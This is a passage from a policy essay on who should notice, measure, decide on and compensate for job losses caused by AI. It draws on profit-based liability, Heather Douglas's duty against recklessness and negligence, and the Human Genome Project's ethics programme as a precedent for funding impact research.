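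A duty based on profit differs from ordinary legal liability. Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that responsibility should follow fault (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That rule could help someone harmed by a carelessly tested model, but not a bookkeeper who lost a job because the model worked. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold someone accountable on other grounds, including "deep pockets", and a profit-based duty would rest on such grounds.

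But employers profit too. In the earlier example, two million workers each lose $60,000 a year. If their employers pay $20 billion a year for the agents that replace them, the employers save $120 billion in wages and keep $100 billion. The labs receive the other $20 billion, a sixth of the total, before paying for computing power. If a programme of retraining and wage insurance cost $30 billion a year, a charge in proportion to these gains would take $5 billion from the labs and $25 billion from the employers. Some of the employers' savings would reach customers through lower prices, so customers arguably owe something too.

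A critic might add that the makers of spreadsheets and tractors never compensated anyone, but displaced clerks and farm workers often fared badly, so the precedent is a poor reason for AI labs to do the same. A stronger argument for leaving compensation to government is that only a tax can collect money fairly from so many beneficiaries, and only a government can levy one. Labs would then owe their share of the tax and perhaps some support for the law that creates it. Profiting from AI does not make them experts in retraining or give them a right to run the programme.

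### The duty not to be reckless or negligent

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to think of a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Doing valuable research does not excuse scientists from either duty.

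Whether a consequence is foreseeable depends on what other people in the field can see. Nobody could have blamed James Chadwick for failing to predict the atomic bomb when he discovered the neutron in 1932. But within months of the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, physicists in several countries were discussing bombs, and a nuclear physicist who had not considered them would have had little excuse.

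Douglas argues that scientists could in principle hand this duty to somebody else, but whoever took it over would have to follow the research closely and have the power to intervene. Scientists would lose much of their freedom to choose how they work, and Douglas expects most of them to prefer keeping the duty.

Under Douglas's condition, an impact researcher can relieve builders of their responsibility only if the researcher knows what the next model can do and can change what happens to it. None of the three largest labs has published a rule giving its economists a say in a release, so by her reasoning the builders still hold that responsibility.

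At least one signatory of the July letter, Dean Ball of OpenAI, used the same standard when he wrote that it would be "negligent" to have no plan for slowing AI development in case the need arose. A natural question is whether it would also be negligent to have no plan for job losses.

It is harder to show that causing job losses is reckless, because a reckless risk has to be unreasonable, and many economists would consider the loss of some jobs reasonable in exchange for growth. A baker who opens a cheaper shop knows that the old bakery may close, and nobody calls that reckless, because customers benefit and the law allows it.

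The comparison has limits, since a new bakery doesn't threaten bakers in every town at once. Even so, a lab could probably launch an office agent under Douglas's argument, but its builders would have to think about whom it may harm, and reconsider if they learn that the harm is grave and the benefits slight. This need not take an engineer much time. A builder who describes a worrying capability to an economist, and makes sure the economist understands it, has probably been careful enough.

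### Which tasks the arguments cover

None of the seven arguments is much help with all four tasks, though they all sound general. The table leaves a cell empty where an argument is little help.

| Argument | Noticing | Measuring | Deciding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | | Economists should lead | | |
| Legitimacy | | | Governments should make the main choices | Governments should choose who gets help |
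| Unpredictability | | Continue after release | Don't rely on forecasts alone | |
| Competition | | | Rules should bind every lab | |
| Builders know first | Builders are best placed | | Builders can adjust timing and design | |
| Profit | | | | Labs should pay a share |
| Ordinary duty of care | Builders must look for foreseeable harm | | Builders must not take unreasonable risks | |

None of the four arguments for the split gives builders a reason to ignore what their models can do. A builder who accepted all four, and left the studies to economists and the choices to parliament, would still have to tell someone if a new model could do a trainee's job.

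The arguments conflict most over who should make decisions. The arguments about legitimacy and competition support leaving them to governments, while the argument about timing supports leaving them to builders, because a government may act years too late. The conflict is smaller if the lab's decisions are temporary. With a three-month delay and notice to the authorities, a lab can act on its early knowledge and still leave the lasting choice to people whom voters can remove.

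### A precedent: the Human Genome Project's ethics programme

Scientists have paid for this kind of work from their own budget before. When James Watson took charge of the genome effort at the US National Institutes of Health in 1988, he announced that some of its money would fund studies of its ethical, legal and social implications. The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, began in 1990. The Institutes spent about 3% of their genome research budget on this work at first and later 5%, and a 1993 law required them to spend at least 5%. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3%.

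Unlike an ordinary grant, a percentage of the research budget grows with the science, and after 1993 the scientists could not cut it if they disliked the findings. Economists at frontier labs have no such protection. At the genome project's rates, a lab that spent $10 billion a year on research would owe $300 million to $500 million a year. Anthropic has pledged a generous but fixed total of $350 million for economic research and fellowships.

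The programme paid for extensive research on genetic testing, privacy and discrimination, and trained many of the people who later worked in the field. Some of this research informed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which prohibits American health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes, but does not cover life insurance. Other campaigners and scientists also worked for the law, so the programme was only partly responsible for it.

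Critics objected that the programme had no power. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives complained that the programme had no way to turn its research into policy. Its researchers could not stop or redirect the mapping. Because the project paid them, some people suspected that their real function was to keep critics busy. Anthropic's institute and OpenAI's economists face a similar complaint.

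The lack of power may have mattered less for genes than it would for AI. Mapping DNA did little harm in itself. The main danger was what insurers and employers might do with the results, and lawmakers could regulate insurers and employers separately. The case for leaving job losses to labour law is similar. But the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act came 18 years after the project began. If AI transforms white-collar work within five to ten years, as David Duvenaud expects, a law that took 18 years would come long after firms had stopped hiring trainees.

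The genome project also released its data to everyone, whereas a lab's economists depend on records that the company controls. A lab that copied the fixed percentage would therefore need to give outsiders access to its data. It would also need a rule, which the genome project did without, that whoever approves a release must answer the economists' findings in writing. This rule would ensure that the people launching the model knew about the findings, but it would not give the economists a veto, so the objection about legitimacy would hardly apply.
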